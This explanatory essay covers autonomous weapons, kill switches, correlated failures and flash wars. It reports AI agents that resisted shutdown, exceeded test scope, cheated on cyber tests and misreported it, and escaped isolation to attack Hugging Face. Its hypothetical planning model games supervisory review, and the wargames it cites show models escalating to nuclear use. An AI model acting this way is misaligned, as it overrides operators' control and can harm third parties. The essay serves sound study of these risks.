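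Subtracting points for killing the operator would not fully solve the problem either, because the drone could still prevent an abort by flying out of radio range.

### What AI agents have done in tests

Better evidence comes from AI agents, which are general-purpose language models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. In 2025 the non-profit Palisade Research reported that several leading models sometimes disabled a mechanism that was about to shut them down before they had finished a set of tasks. Researchers at Google DeepMind replied that the models had conflicting instructions to finish the tasks and to allow the shutdown. When the instructions made clear that the shutdown came first, the models stopped resisting. Palisade later reported that some models still sometimes interfered after being explicitly told not to.

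If ambiguity is the main explanation, the models' behavior came from unclear orders rather than a drive to survive. But this is only partly reassuring for a military, because orders in war are often ambiguous. A system told both to destroy a missile battery at all costs and to obey any recall would have a similar conflict.

The same question came up over an incident at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). In July 2026, AISI gave agents a simulated network to attack and live internet access. It found 19 actions beyond the scope of the test, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Most of the 19 came from one sustained effort by a single agent. The agents had not been told explicitly how they could use the internet, and OpenAI notes that AISI considers this a possible contributing cause. But AISI also said the test's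 design did not fully explain the behaviour, because some agents went out of bounds even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly (Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*).

In September, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. These attacks tamper with software that other people will later install.

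This finding doesn't show how often Astra would exceed its orders in ordinary work. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, the researchers chose difficult challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be available by accident. Other models simulated the results of every action, so nobody was harmed. The comparison with earlier models is more informative, and it suggests that a more capable model isn't necessarily more obedient. But Socket also reports that Astra received fewer warnings for misaligned behaviour overall, so a model can get worse in one respect even as it improves in general.

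AISI found that every model it checked for cheating on cyber tests tried to cheat, and that the models did not reliably admit it when asked. The reasoning they wrote as they worked often did not mention the cheating either. The models may not have been planning to deceive anyone, but a supervisor who relied on their accounts would have missed the problem. Clean test results are also weak evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

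### The Hugging Face incident

The largest documented case began in another test of hacking skills. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on isolated computers escaped and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to the test.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents gained access to the internet on July 8 and compromised parts of Hugging Face's working systems between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own network on July 19 and concluded on July 20, nine days after the break-in started, that its agents were probably the source.

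OpenAI discovered its role in the attack partly by accident. On July 16 it contacted Hugging Face about the attack, apparently unaware that it was involved, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* by the software developer Willison. Four days later it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen login details and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

METR, an independent research institute, found that about 700 OpenAI agents directly attacked Hugging Face over six days, and that about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board (Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026). OpenAI had meant most of these agents to work alone.

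The agents worked competently towards passing the test, so none of this was a malfunction in the ordinary sense. They treated the limits on what they could reach as part of the problem to solve. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes their behaviour to a tendency to cheat for higher scores and a reluctance to give up. Of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among the 198 (out of 898) that OpenAI's models had never solved. One agent described the attack in its reasoning as "arguably unauthorized" but carried on.

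The attack did not improve the agents' scores. Most of them already had the right answer but believed that the grading software would also check how they had found it, which OpenAI's version did not do. A misaligned system can therefore do a lot of damage without gaining anything, because it is wrong about what will earn it a reward.

The agents' secrecy does not explain why OpenAI took so long to stop them. In late May, nearly eight weeks before OpenAI identified the source of the attack, an internal team had seen one agent using a message board and others reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to the same kind of test but advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July the agents' activity knocked out a shared service. OpenAI repaired it, closed the routes it knew about and resumed testing on July 7. By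 the next day, agents had found a new way onto the internet.

People had noticed the signs, but those in charge of the response did not understand what they meant. Understanding the signs was also the step that took longest at Three Mile Island. Unlike an ordinary malfunction, however, the system looked for another way to do what the repair had stopped.

The published accounts describe agents getting round restrictions, which is different from fighting a shutdown. OpenAI had also turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it says the protections on its released products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. OpenAI is assessing its own products, although two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the agents' behaviour separately.

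### Would a weapon behave like this?

Most of the AI-guided drones now flying over Ukraine almost certainly could not deliberately resist an abort. Their narrow image classifiers don't make plans that an abort would interrupt, and they have no means of preventing one. If such a drone fails to stop when ordered to, the likely explanations are jamming or a software bug.

A drone trained by trial and error in a simulator could learn to avoid human intervention without making any plans. Suppose the simulated operators abort 30% of missions when they have a good radio link, and none when hills block it. Routes behind the hills will score higher on average, so training will favour them. The finished drone will tend to fly where operators can't reach it by radio, and its designers may mistake this for clever use of terrain.

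Engineers may be able to prevent this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a 2016 result by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showing that some learning methods can learn the same behaviour as if nobody had interrupted them, as long as interruptions do not come too often.

The comparison with AI agents becomes closer when a general-purpose model plans missions or directs many units. Suppose a model is ordered to destroy the air defences in a sector by dawn, and has learned that headquarters reviews its plans at two in the morning and often cancels them. It could schedule the launches for half past one. It could also divide a large strike that needs a general's approval into several small ones that don't, or describe doubtful targets as confirmed. An ambitious staff officer might do the same, and a supervisor watching for an open refusal to obey could approve every step.

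Stix and colleagues recommend judging such a system by where it operates, what it can affect and what it is allowed to do, because researchers still understand too little about its inner workings. On that view, a model with the wrong goal is less dangerous when it drafts a plan on an isolated computer than when it has a direct link to launchers. They also warn that future systems might manipulate poorly informed users into giving them more access. The near miss with the Chinese ship suggests this might not take much skill, since commanders acted on a chatbot's error just because it reached them in a familiar format.

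The laboratory results might not carry over directly to military systems. OpenAI's agents had days to work, enormous computing power and hundreds of peers, while a small drone has a cheap computer and perhaps half an hour of battery life. But a planning model at headquarters could have far more time and computing power than a drone. It would also probably receive some impossible tasks, which seem to have driven the agents to extreme behavior in July.

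### Does war make misalignment more likely?

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts that are not direct fights between great powers might increase the risk from misaligned AI. A government that fears losing may deploy a system before anyone has properly checked its goals. If the war has killed or exhausted its officials, it may also hand their decisions to software, giving a misaligned system more information and power. War also makes failures harder to deal with, because outside experts can't observe what is happening, can't easily tell whether AI caused it, and may have no safe way to reach the system and shut it down.

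The paper describes this as the most speculative of its three hypotheses and does not quantify it. The hypothesis applies only if the countries or groups at war obtain AI systems capable enough to pose the problem. It also assumes that safety requires giving up some speed or performance, which may be false. War could make commanders more cautious, since a weapon that fails in battle can be disastrous for the side that uses it. The paper also leaves open whether war would add much to the pressure that ordinary commercial and political competition already creates. Satellite images and AI monitoring might make conflict zones easier to observe, and a system kept separate from others would avoid some of the failures the paper describes.

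The argument about rushed deployment seems weakest for open disobedience, because commanders would quickly stop using a weapon that routinely ignored orders. They would have less reason to reject a system that went wrong only in rare situations, particularly if it was helping them win battles.

The argument about detection is more convincing, because in war almost any strange behaviour has an innocent explanation. Engineers will investigate if a drone stops responding during a peacetime exercise, but if it stops responding over a heavily jammed front line, its crew will blame the jamming. They will nearly always be right, so they would have little reason to investigate a drone that had learned to fly where their signals couldn't reach it.

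## How far could a failure spread beyond one weapon?

If a crew wrongly blames jamming for one drone's odd behaviour, the flaw that caused it may remain in every other drone of that model, and those drones can repeat the error. A failure can also spread when the other side mistakes the error for a deliberate attack and fires back, and that harm can continue long after the faulty weapon has stopped.

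### Why identical software fails together

Armies cope with human error partly because people make different errors. Scharre argues that different people in the same situation may reach very different conclusions, so thousands of soldiers are extremely unlikely to make the same mistake. But copies of one program normally produce the same output when given the same input.

An army that records only the average number of mistakes can miss this difference. Suppose 50 operators each identify one radar a day, and each has a 2% chance of getting it wrong, independently of the others. On average one operator a day makes a mistake, and the chance that five or more do on the same day is only about 1 in 300. Now suppose 50 drones do the same job and share a flaw that some condition, perhaps an unusual radar signal, triggers on 2% of days. The average is still one mistake a day, but all 50 drones are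 wrong on the same days.

In a common-mode failure, one event disables several safeguards that seemed independent. Scharre's example is the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, which had 13 backup generators to run its cooling pumps if the power failed. In 2011 an earthquake cut the power. The tsunami that followed came over the 30-foot flood walls and knocked out 12 of the generators, which stood on low ground.

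A software update is probably the easiest way to give a whole fleet the same fault. An army could install a coding error in every drone overnight, before anyone had seen one drone fail. Knight Capital's engineers did something similar when they tried to fix a fault on one server and spread it to all eight. Weapons can also fail together when they meet the same situation, as the F-22s did when they lost their computers crossing the date line.

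Shared training data can give weapons from different makers the same blind spot. If two companies train their image classifiers on the same summer photographs of enemy tanks, both may do badly in snow. An army that bought from both companies would have less protection against a shared failure than it thought.

An enemy can also trigger a shared fault deliberately and choose when. An enemy who discovers a decoy that makes drones attack their own side would gain more by saving it for a major battle than by using it on one drone, after which the army might notice and fix the flaw. Scharre points out that soldiers have some resistance to such tricks, since a soldier who hears a radio order to attack friendly forces will probably suspect a ruse.

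People share training, doctrine and displays, so their mistakes aren't fully independent either. An Army investigation after the 2003 shootdowns criticised the Patriot community for "trusting the system without question". If 50 operators accept whatever the software proposes, they will all approve the same error and provide no more protection against it than one operator would.

A check is more useful if it works differently from what it is checking. Scharre describes C-RAM, an American system that protects bases from rockets and mortar rounds. Its software sets no-fire zones around friendly aircraft, and a person then confirms that the target is a rocket or mortar round and that no friendly aircraft is in the way. A single flaw could defeat both checks, but that is less likely than if the second check were a copy of the first.

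### Fifty drones instead of one

The imaginary drone from earlier carries eight missiles, attacks every two minutes and causes three casualties per attack. If an army flies 50 of these drones and the same fault makes every attack wrong, the total harm is 50 times the harm from one drone.

| Human role | Wrong attacks per drone | Wrong attacks by 50 drones | Casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator approves each attack and refuses after the first error | 1 | 50 | 150 |
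| Supervisor halts the drone after 6 minutes | 3 | 150 | 450 |
| No link to the drone | 8 | 400 | 1,200 |

The 450 casualties in the second row depend on all 50 drones stopping at the six-minute mark, which would require a supervisor for each drone or a single command that reaches all of them. Suppose instead that one supervisor takes six minutes to understand the problem and then has to halt the drones one at a time, at 30 seconds each. The last drone would receive its order after half an hour, and more than half of the drones would have fired all their missiles before their orders arrived. The fleet would make about 350 wrong attacks and cause more than 1,000 casualties, not many fewer than if there were no link at all.

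Operators who approve each attack might allow fewer wrong attacks than the first row suggests. If the first operator to see a wrong attack could warn the other 49 before they approved theirs, most of the 50 wrong attacks would not happen.

### Why most shared failures would be partial

These totals assume that every copy meets the conditions that trigger the fault and finds enough targets to use up its missiles. Real fleets would rarely satisfy both assumptions. Some drones would be on the ground, some would have an older version of the software, and the rest would be looking at different things from different angles. If only one drone in ten met the triggering conditions, there would be 15 wrong attacks and 45 casualties with supervision, or 40 wrong attacks and 120 casualties without a link. The drones would also share a limited number of targets. With 60 friendly radars in reach, a fleet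 could make 400 wrong attacks only by hitting the same sites repeatedly.

The Patriot record supports this. The overly broad criteria that matched the Tornado were presumably in the software of all 60 or so batteries, yet only one battery shot down a Tornado. The flaw had to coincide with other failures that night, such as the silent transponder. Scharre nevertheless thinks the same combination could have occurred again. Patriot batteries had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training, and he argues that a fully autonomous version, with nobody to halt it, could have shot down far more. Nobody can test that claim, but the training record makes it more plausible than the two wartime accidents alone would.

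A large failure would also be easier to recognise. A commander might blame one wrong attack on bad luck, but not 50 in the same minute. The hardest case may be a fault that affects five drones out of 50, because that is enough to do serious harm but few enough to look like the ordinary mistakes of a battle. An army that launched its drones in stages would have a chance to see the first group fail before the rest were in the air.

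### How a swarm can pass on an error

So far each drone has made the mistake by itself. In a swarm, drones share what they detect, so a drone with working sensors can attack the wrong target because it received a false detection from another drone.

Sharing can also make a weak guess look certain. Suppose one drone gets a poor view of a radar, and its software puts the odds that the radar is hostile at four to one, or 80%. It sends this estimate to three other drones that can't see the radar, and each passes the estimate on as if it were its own. A program that started from even odds and treated the four reports as independent evidence would multiply them together:

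**4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 to one, or about 99.6%**

No drone has taken a second look, so the correct figure is still 80%. If the swarm needs 95% confidence before it attacks, this counting error is enough to start an attack.

Engineers can reduce the problem by labelling each report with the original sighting, so that the software counts each sighting only once. This doesn't help much if the other drones look at the radar themselves but use the same faulty classifier, because they will probably classify it the same way as the first drone. A different kind of sensor, or a person, would provide a better check. People can also make this error. According to Central Command, two batteries and a command centre reinforced one another's mistake before the F/A-18 shootdown.

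A swarm can spread corrections in the same way. A drone with a better view might report that the radar is friendly, and the others could hold their fire. Whether they do depends on the rule the designers chose for settling disagreements between drones. Errors will spread easily if any drone with high confidence in a target can start an attack. Letting any drone veto an attack will make the swarm more cautious, but one faulty drone or one forged message could then disable the whole swarm.

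### Normal accidents

Charles Perrow, the sociologist who studied Three Mile Island, called such failures "normal accidents". His theory concerns systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts interact in ways the designers did not foresee, as when a leaky seal at the plant shut off two pumps in a different system. In a tightly coupled system, a failure spreads so quickly that people have little time or room to improvise. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so although many things can go wrong, the staff usually have days to sort them out.

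Perrow called accidents in these systems "normal" because they are inevitable over a long enough period, even though they may be unlikely on any given day. Scharre adds that designers often can't predict how frequently they will happen. Extra safeguards help, but they also add parts that can fail, such as the safety valve that drained the reactor at Three Mile Island.

The theory is a poor guide to how often a weapon will fail, because an accident can be inevitable whether it happens once a year or once in a thousand years. Scharre accepts that nuclear power and space travel have become safer since the 1970s, even though neither has become simple. The theory is more useful as a reason to limit the damage when a weapon does fail. Perrow himself concluded that with some systems people must "live and die with their risks, shut them down, or radically redesign them".

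Unlike a power plant, automated weapons on opposite sides of a border form a complex system that nobody designed. Neither army can test the combined system before a crisis, because neither will show the other its software.

### Flash wars

A "flash war" is a conflict that automated systems start or widen faster than people can intervene. The name comes from the "flash crash", the stock market crash of May 2010 described earlier. Trading firms had kept their programs secret from competitors, so nobody could have predicted how the programs would react to one another.

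A military version might begin over a disputed strait that two countries patrol with autonomous drones. Suppose one country has programmed its drones to jam any radar that tracks them for more than ten seconds. The other country's drones treat jamming as an attack and fire at its source. The first country's remaining drones then defend the one under fire. Within a minute several aircraft are down, although every program followed its instructions and neither government decided to fight. Officials on each side may have approved these rules because each one looked defensive on its own.

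Competition could push armies towards this arrangement even if they dislike it. Scharre (2019), in *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, describes an arms race in speed, in which each country removes people from decisions so it can act faster than its rivals. CNAS (2021) reports that Chinese scholars call combat too fast for human control a battlefield "singularity", and some Americans call it "hyperwar". CNAS warns that people could then lose control over escalation and find it harder to end a war.

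The automatic trading halts that followed the flash crash have no equivalent between enemies. As Scharre puts it, "there are no referees to call time out in war". Two governments could agree on limits in advance, but each would find it hard to check what the other had put in its software. A missile strike also can't be undone, whereas exchanges cancelled many of the most extreme trades of that afternoon in 2010, and prices recovered most of their losses the same day.

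In other respects the comparison makes war look faster than it is. Trading programs act in microseconds, while a drone has to fly to its target and carries a limited number of missiles. The fight over the strait would probably end when the drones there had used up their missiles or destroyed one another. Their governments would then face a crisis, but they could manage it over hours or days, and people would still have to order a wider war. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* similarly describes the danger from the speed of autonomous weapons as tactical. Cyberspace may be an exception. Scharre thinks an attack there could have global effects in seconds.

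### What war games and simulations have found

There is no confirmed case of a flash war, so most of the evidence comes from wargames. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), from the American research organisation RAND, describes one in which human players commanded forces that included AI and autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Players also changed how autonomous their systems were to signal resolve. A government that made its systems more autonomous for this reason in a real crisis would give up human control when it was most likely to need it.

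RAND also expected machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that an opponent wants to de-escalate. According to a related article from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, people will have to deter machines, and machines will have to deter both people and each other. RAND calls its report exploratory. A war game can show that a chain of events is possible, but it provides little evidence of how likely it is.

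*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in place of human players. The models played national decision-makers who could negotiate trade deals, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons, and another model worked out the consequences. All five showed statistically significant escalation early on, and some of it was sudden and hard to predict. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but most of the models occasionally chose violent or nuclear action.

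Those models are long out of date, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reports that Xu and colleagues got similar results in 2025 with 12 newer ones. Stronger reasoning did not remove the problem, and in some simulations a model launched a nuclear strike against its supervisor's orders.

The most detailed simulation is in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both models announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

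Payne built accidents into the game. An action at the nuclear level had a 5% to 15% chance of becoming one to three steps more severe. The side that had the accident knew it was unintended, but its opponent saw only the more severe action. Accidents happened in 86% of the games.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once. According to the paper's main text, GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident after choosing something less extreme, though some of the footnotes describe it as a choice. In one of these games, GPT-5.2 had ordered nuclear strikes that it called "strictly limited to military targets", and the accident turned them into a full nuclear attack.

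The models did not always try to correct their own accidents. After one accident, Gemini reasoned that its opponent would now think it more reckless than it was, and decided to take advantage of this. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession. After a nuclear-level action, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

The rules of the game probably explain some of this aggression. The side that chose the more severe action gained territory, and a side that gained enough territory won, so a model playing to win had a reason to escalate. It also would not suffer any of the war's damage. GPT-5.2 escalated much further when games had a deadline. On a scale where all-out war scored 1,000, its median peak was 900 in those games and 175 in open-ended ones. Payne acknowledges that the deadline games also differed in other ways, and that 21 games are too few for firm statistics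 on every finding.

The simulations don't show how a drone's image classifier would behave, because a classifier has no information about the crisis and can't choose between a concession and a nuclear threat. Payne writes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions, but he expects AI to play a growing part in selecting targets and assessing escalation. The simulations are more relevant to that work. A planning model that always described compromise as weakness could influence every headquarters that used it, so the shared fault would be in advice rather than in a weapon. The near miss with the Chinese ship suggests that commanders might not notice where the advice came from.

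Different models would not all push their users in the same direction. In a 40-turn game between two copies of GPT-5.2, neither went beyond nuclear signalling. In a different scenario, a game between two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 reached nuclear use by the fourth turn.

### How states have absorbed accidents

Real governments have often been more restrained than these models. On March 9, 2022, India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan. Both countries have nuclear weapons. The missile flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan and damaged some property, but killed nobody. Pakistan protested and demanded a joint investigation, but did not retaliate. India admitted the launch two days later and blamed a technical malfunction during maintenance. It later dismissed three air force officers for not following procedure.

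Leaders have also held back after deaths, even when they had planned to attack. According to Scharre's 2019 paper, American leaders decided during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 that they would attack if the Soviets shot down one of their reconnaissance planes over Cuba. The Soviets shot one down, and the Americans changed their minds. An automated system with the original instruction would have attacked. Scharre argues that a weapon can work perfectly and still do something its government no longer wants, because people are bad at predicting what they will prefer in a crisis.

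One officer's doubts may have prevented a Soviet nuclear strike in 1983. On September 26, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real first strike would involve far more than five, so he reported a malfunction. He was right. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. It is unclear what his superiors would have done if he had reported an attack.

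The United States killed 290 people when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, but this did not lead to a wider war between the two countries. Iran accused the Americans of doing so deliberately, yet about two weeks later it accepted a United Nations ceasefire in its war with Iraq. But Iran was exhausted after eight years of fighting, and a stronger country might have responded differently.

These cases are good evidence that one accident does not usually start a war, but weaker evidence that accidents are safe. Kempkey and colleagues point out that none of the Cold War's proxy wars became a direct war between great powers, but they attribute this to constant and sometimes barely successful management of a high risk. Governments could talk to each other directly, had hours to make decisions, recognised each other's nuclear red lines and could distance themselves from their allies' actions. Kempkey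 and colleagues expect AI to weaken some of these protections, though they also think it could help governments manage crises.

In the paper's model, the chance that a smaller conflict becomes a great-power war depends partly on how often attempts to calm it down fail. A small drop in the success rate of these attempts can therefore greatly increase the chance of war. For example, using invented numbers, if the success rate fell from 95% to 90%, the failure rate would rise from 5% to 10%, and the chance of war would double.

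### What makes restraint less likely

Repeated strikes are harder to accept as an accident than the single missile Pakistan had to interpret, and a shared fault could cause many of them. If 50 drones with no communications link made 400 wrong attacks in 15 minutes, the victim would see what looked like a coordinated offensive. Its commanders would have good reason to respond before anyone could explain the error.

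Deaths make it harder for leaders to back down, even when they believe the attack was an accident. Scharre warns that an incident that killed an adversary's troops could inflame public opinion even after people had regained control of the weapon. The harm would then depend on politics, which a command to stop the weapon would not affect.

A government's claim that its software had failed would not be very convincing on its own, because a government that had attacked on purpose would say the same thing. Scharre makes this point about 1983, when the Soviets could have used the hotline to ask Washington whether it had launched missiles but would have expected a denial either way. A government would be more believable if it grounded the rest of its fleet and told the other side where its remaining drones were, though this would give useful information to a possible enemy.

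A defence ministry would also have to know what had happened. OpenAI took nine days to conclude that its own agents were probably behind the attack on Hugging Face. A ministry facing a similar delay might sincerely deny an attack that its weapons had carried out, and lose its credibility just before it needed to explain the attack.

Nuclear forces nearby make all of this more dangerous, especially if the weapon targets radars, because some radars warn of incoming nuclear missiles. If faulty drones destroyed those radars, the country that owned them would lose that warning, as it might expect to at the start of a nuclear attack, and could have only minutes to decide whether one was coming. Kempkey and colleagues list India and Pakistan among today's high-risk cases, partly because the two countries now have rival great powers backing them for the first time. If 50 armed drones had crossed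 that border in 2022 instead of one unarmed missile, Pakistan's officers would have had far more reason to believe they were under attack.

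## When would a kill switch work?

A government whose drones had attacked a neighbour by mistake would want to stop them before the neighbour fired back. A kill switch is a command or device by which a person halts, disarms or destroys a weapon already in operation. It needs five things:

1. Someone who knows that the weapon is failing and that it is time to use the switch.
2. A link that can carry the order to the weapon.
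3. A receiver in the weapon that still works when something else in it has gone wrong.
4. A safe state for the weapon to enter, in which it does less harm than it would by carrying on.
5. Enough time for all of this before the weapon has done most of its damage.

If each of these were in place 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five would be in place only 59% of the time. Tests on a working drone would also make the switch look more reliable than it is, because whatever causes a failure may disable the switch too. A power fault can knock out the targeting computer and the radio together, and an enemy who sets out decoys is probably jamming radio signals as well.

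The first and last conditions often go unmet just because people are slow to notice and understand a failure, as described earlier. The other three depend mostly on how engineers build the weapon and what the enemy does to it.

### The main designs

The simplest kill switch is an abort command, which orders the weapon to break off its attack. It is cheap because it uses the radio and software the weapon already has. But the program that picks targets may never act on the order if it has frozen.

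A disarm command leaves the drone flying but stops it from firing. Engineers can build in a switch, controlled by a separate receiver, that physically breaks the circuit between the computer and the missiles, so that no error in the targeting software could launch one. The switch would also be harder for a misaligned system to bypass. Disarming is less effective when the munition is itself the missile, since a Harpy with a disarmed warhead would still crash into something. People can also undo the disarming by mistake, as an officer did with the Patriot launchers in 2003.

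An order to return to base saves the aircraft but requires it to do more than the other designs do. A drone that can no longer determine its position could respond to the order by flying the wrong way.

Flight termination systems protect the receiver best. On a missile range, safety officers follow each test missile with their own tracking equipment. If it strays, they send a destruct command to a receiver that has its own antenna and battery and does not depend on the guidance computer. The receiver then shuts off the engine or sets off a charge. This is safe on a range because the ground or sea below has been cleared. Over a town, the wreckage and any remaining ammunition could fall on people.

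The last design needs no order, because the aircraft does something its engineers chose in advance if it loses its link. Usually, according to Fern et al., it flies a pre-programmed path back to base, where its crew can reach it again over a line-of-sight radio link. These procedures vary a great deal between aircraft and missions, and aircraft don't always follow them as their crews expect. Fern et al. give the examples of the RQ-170, a classified American stealth drone lost in the Middle East in 2011, and the MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed Navy helicopter.

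An operator can also trigger a kill switch by accident. The blog Christian Fighter Pilot cites a Pentagon test report in which a wire from an operator's headset pressed the spacebar and started a Fire Scout helicopter's self-destruct mechanism, though the blog calls the headlines about this sensationalist. Requiring a second keypress would presumably prevent such accidents, but it would also slow the operator slightly in an emergency.

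### When the link goes silent

On August 2, 2010, operators at the Navy's Patuxent River base in Maryland lost contact with a Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, about 75 minutes into a test flight. According to FlightGlobal (2010), it should have returned to base by itself, but it veered northwest and entered the restricted airspace around Washington. A Navy commander quoted in AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace* said the automatic return "did not happen as planned." The Navy said the helicopter strayed 23 miles.

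The operator regained control by switching to another ground control station. Defense Update's *Runaway FireScout Roams over Washington* (2010) reports that this took about 20 minutes and that the incident alerted the American air defence command and the Federal Aviation Administration. The helicopter was then about 40 miles from the capital. A Navy spokesman gave the same distance in NBC4 Washington's *Rogue Navy Aircraft Entered Restricted Air Space*. At the speed it had been flying, the helicopter would have needed about 35 more minutes to reach the capital.

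The Navy blamed a "software anomaly" that kept the helicopter from following its programmed lost-link procedure. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) adds that a user's action contributed. The fleet had flown more than 1,000 hours since December 2006, but the procedure runs only when a link fails, so most of those hours presumably did not test it. A person with a second transmitter succeeded where the automatic fallback failed. The crew also had plenty of time, because an unarmed test helicopter flying in the wrong direction does no harm until it reaches something it could damage.

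On September 13, 2009, the crew of an armed MQ-9 Reaper lost control of the drone during a combat mission over Afghanistan. Harwood, in *USAF Shoots Down Out-of-Control Reaper Over Northern Afghanistan*, writes that they could no longer connect to it or send it control inputs. The US Air Force's official statement, *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan*, says that the drone stayed on a course that would have taken it out of the country, so a crewed aircraft "took proactive measures" to bring it down in a remote area. It hit a mountainside, and there were no reports of civilian injuries.

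*F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2010) reports that the Reaper was heading for Tajikistan, citing leaked Pentagon documents that the New York Times had reported on. After repeated attempts to regain control failed, commanders sent an F-15E fighter from Bagram Airfield, and it destroyed the Reaper's engine with a missile. The Reaper's controller regained the link at the last minute and steered it into the mountain. The fighter was therefore the kill switch, although the restored link let the controller choose where the Reaper crashed.

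Other drones have lost contact and never returned. The US Air Force (2009) reported that a Predator carrying a Hellfire missile lost contact on April 20, 2009, and crashed. Searchers recovered the wreckage the next day. Another Predator lost contact on May 13, and nobody found a crash site, according to the US Air Force's *Air Force officials release Predator accident report* (2009). A third disappeared on September 4, 2017, about 16 hours into its mission. Investigators could not say why its crew could not restore the link, and the aircraft was still missing more than a year later, according to Aviation Today's *Lost satellite link caused 2017 MQ-1B mishap* (2019).

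These cases show that a drone can lose its link and also fail to return automatically. They can't show how often automatic return works, because a drone that loses its link and comes home safely rarely makes the news. All of them involved remotely piloted aircraft, and none attacked a wrong target. A drone that was firing at friendly radars when its link failed would have been much more dangerous than a Reaper that kept flying straight.

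A lost-link procedure can also start at a bad moment, because a response that suits an aircraft high in the air may not suit one on the ground. In Kuwait on September 24, 2020, a Reaper was rolling along the runway after landing when a friendly crew mistakenly tried to launch a second Reaper on the same radio frequency. Air Combat Command's *MQ-9A ACCIDENT INVESTIGATION REPORT RELEASED* (2021) says that the first aircraft lost its link and began an uncontrolled turn to the left. Its lost-link procedure then acted on the engine, and the aircraft ran off the runway and suffered catastrophic damage.

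### The strike on Zaporizhzhia

The Russian drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026 apparently had no link to their operators. About six small fixed-wing drones flew into the Ukrainian city, 14 kilometres from the front line. Operators had sent one towards a petrol station, but it hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student who had tried to run, and two men, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

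Almost everything known about the drone's software comes from a New York Times investigation published on August 24, so the many articles that retell it do not corroborate one another. The fullest retelling is *„Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă*, from the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3.

Ukrainian investigators found video cameras in the wreckage from this attack and others in the city, but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The region's military governor, the city's air defence commander and a crew on duty that day all said that none of the drones was transmitting. Investigators also found Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, and Nvidia confirmed the model from the newspaper's photographs. Ukrainian specialists read the computer's unencrypted contents and said they included images of the terrain, for navigation, and code that showed what kinds of object the drone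 had been trained to attack, including propane tanks.

Investigators inferred that the drone flew to the petrol station and then selected its own target there, most likely the propane tanks. As Antena 3 notes, a missing antenna does not prove this, because a drone can follow a programmed route without one. The newspaper answered that a drone on a fixed route would not need an Nvidia chip. But this drone may have needed the chip to compare the ground below with its stored images, whether or not it also chose targets. The code is therefore the most important evidence, and outsiders have only the Ukrainian description of it.

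It is also unclear which drone the code came from. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) attributes the unencrypted computer to "the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia", but notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians does not appear in the newspaper's article. Reporters saw and photographed two other drones, which had failed to explode. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* also says the computers were in the wreckage of other drones. This matters little if the drones in these attacks were all of the same type, but the evidence does not directly link the code to the three deaths.

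Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, calls this the first documented case of civilians killed by a Russian drone with autonomous targeting. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* includes a condition in her comment, that this is true only if the findings are confirmed. That caveat seems right, because the Ukrainian officials who examined the wreckage also have a reason to publicise Russian attacks on civilians.

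There is also some doubt about the label "autonomous". If a person selected this petrol station and the software only decided which part of it to hit, the Pentagon would probably class the drone as semi-autonomous. If the software could have picked any matching object in the neighbourhood, the drone was an autonomous weapon.

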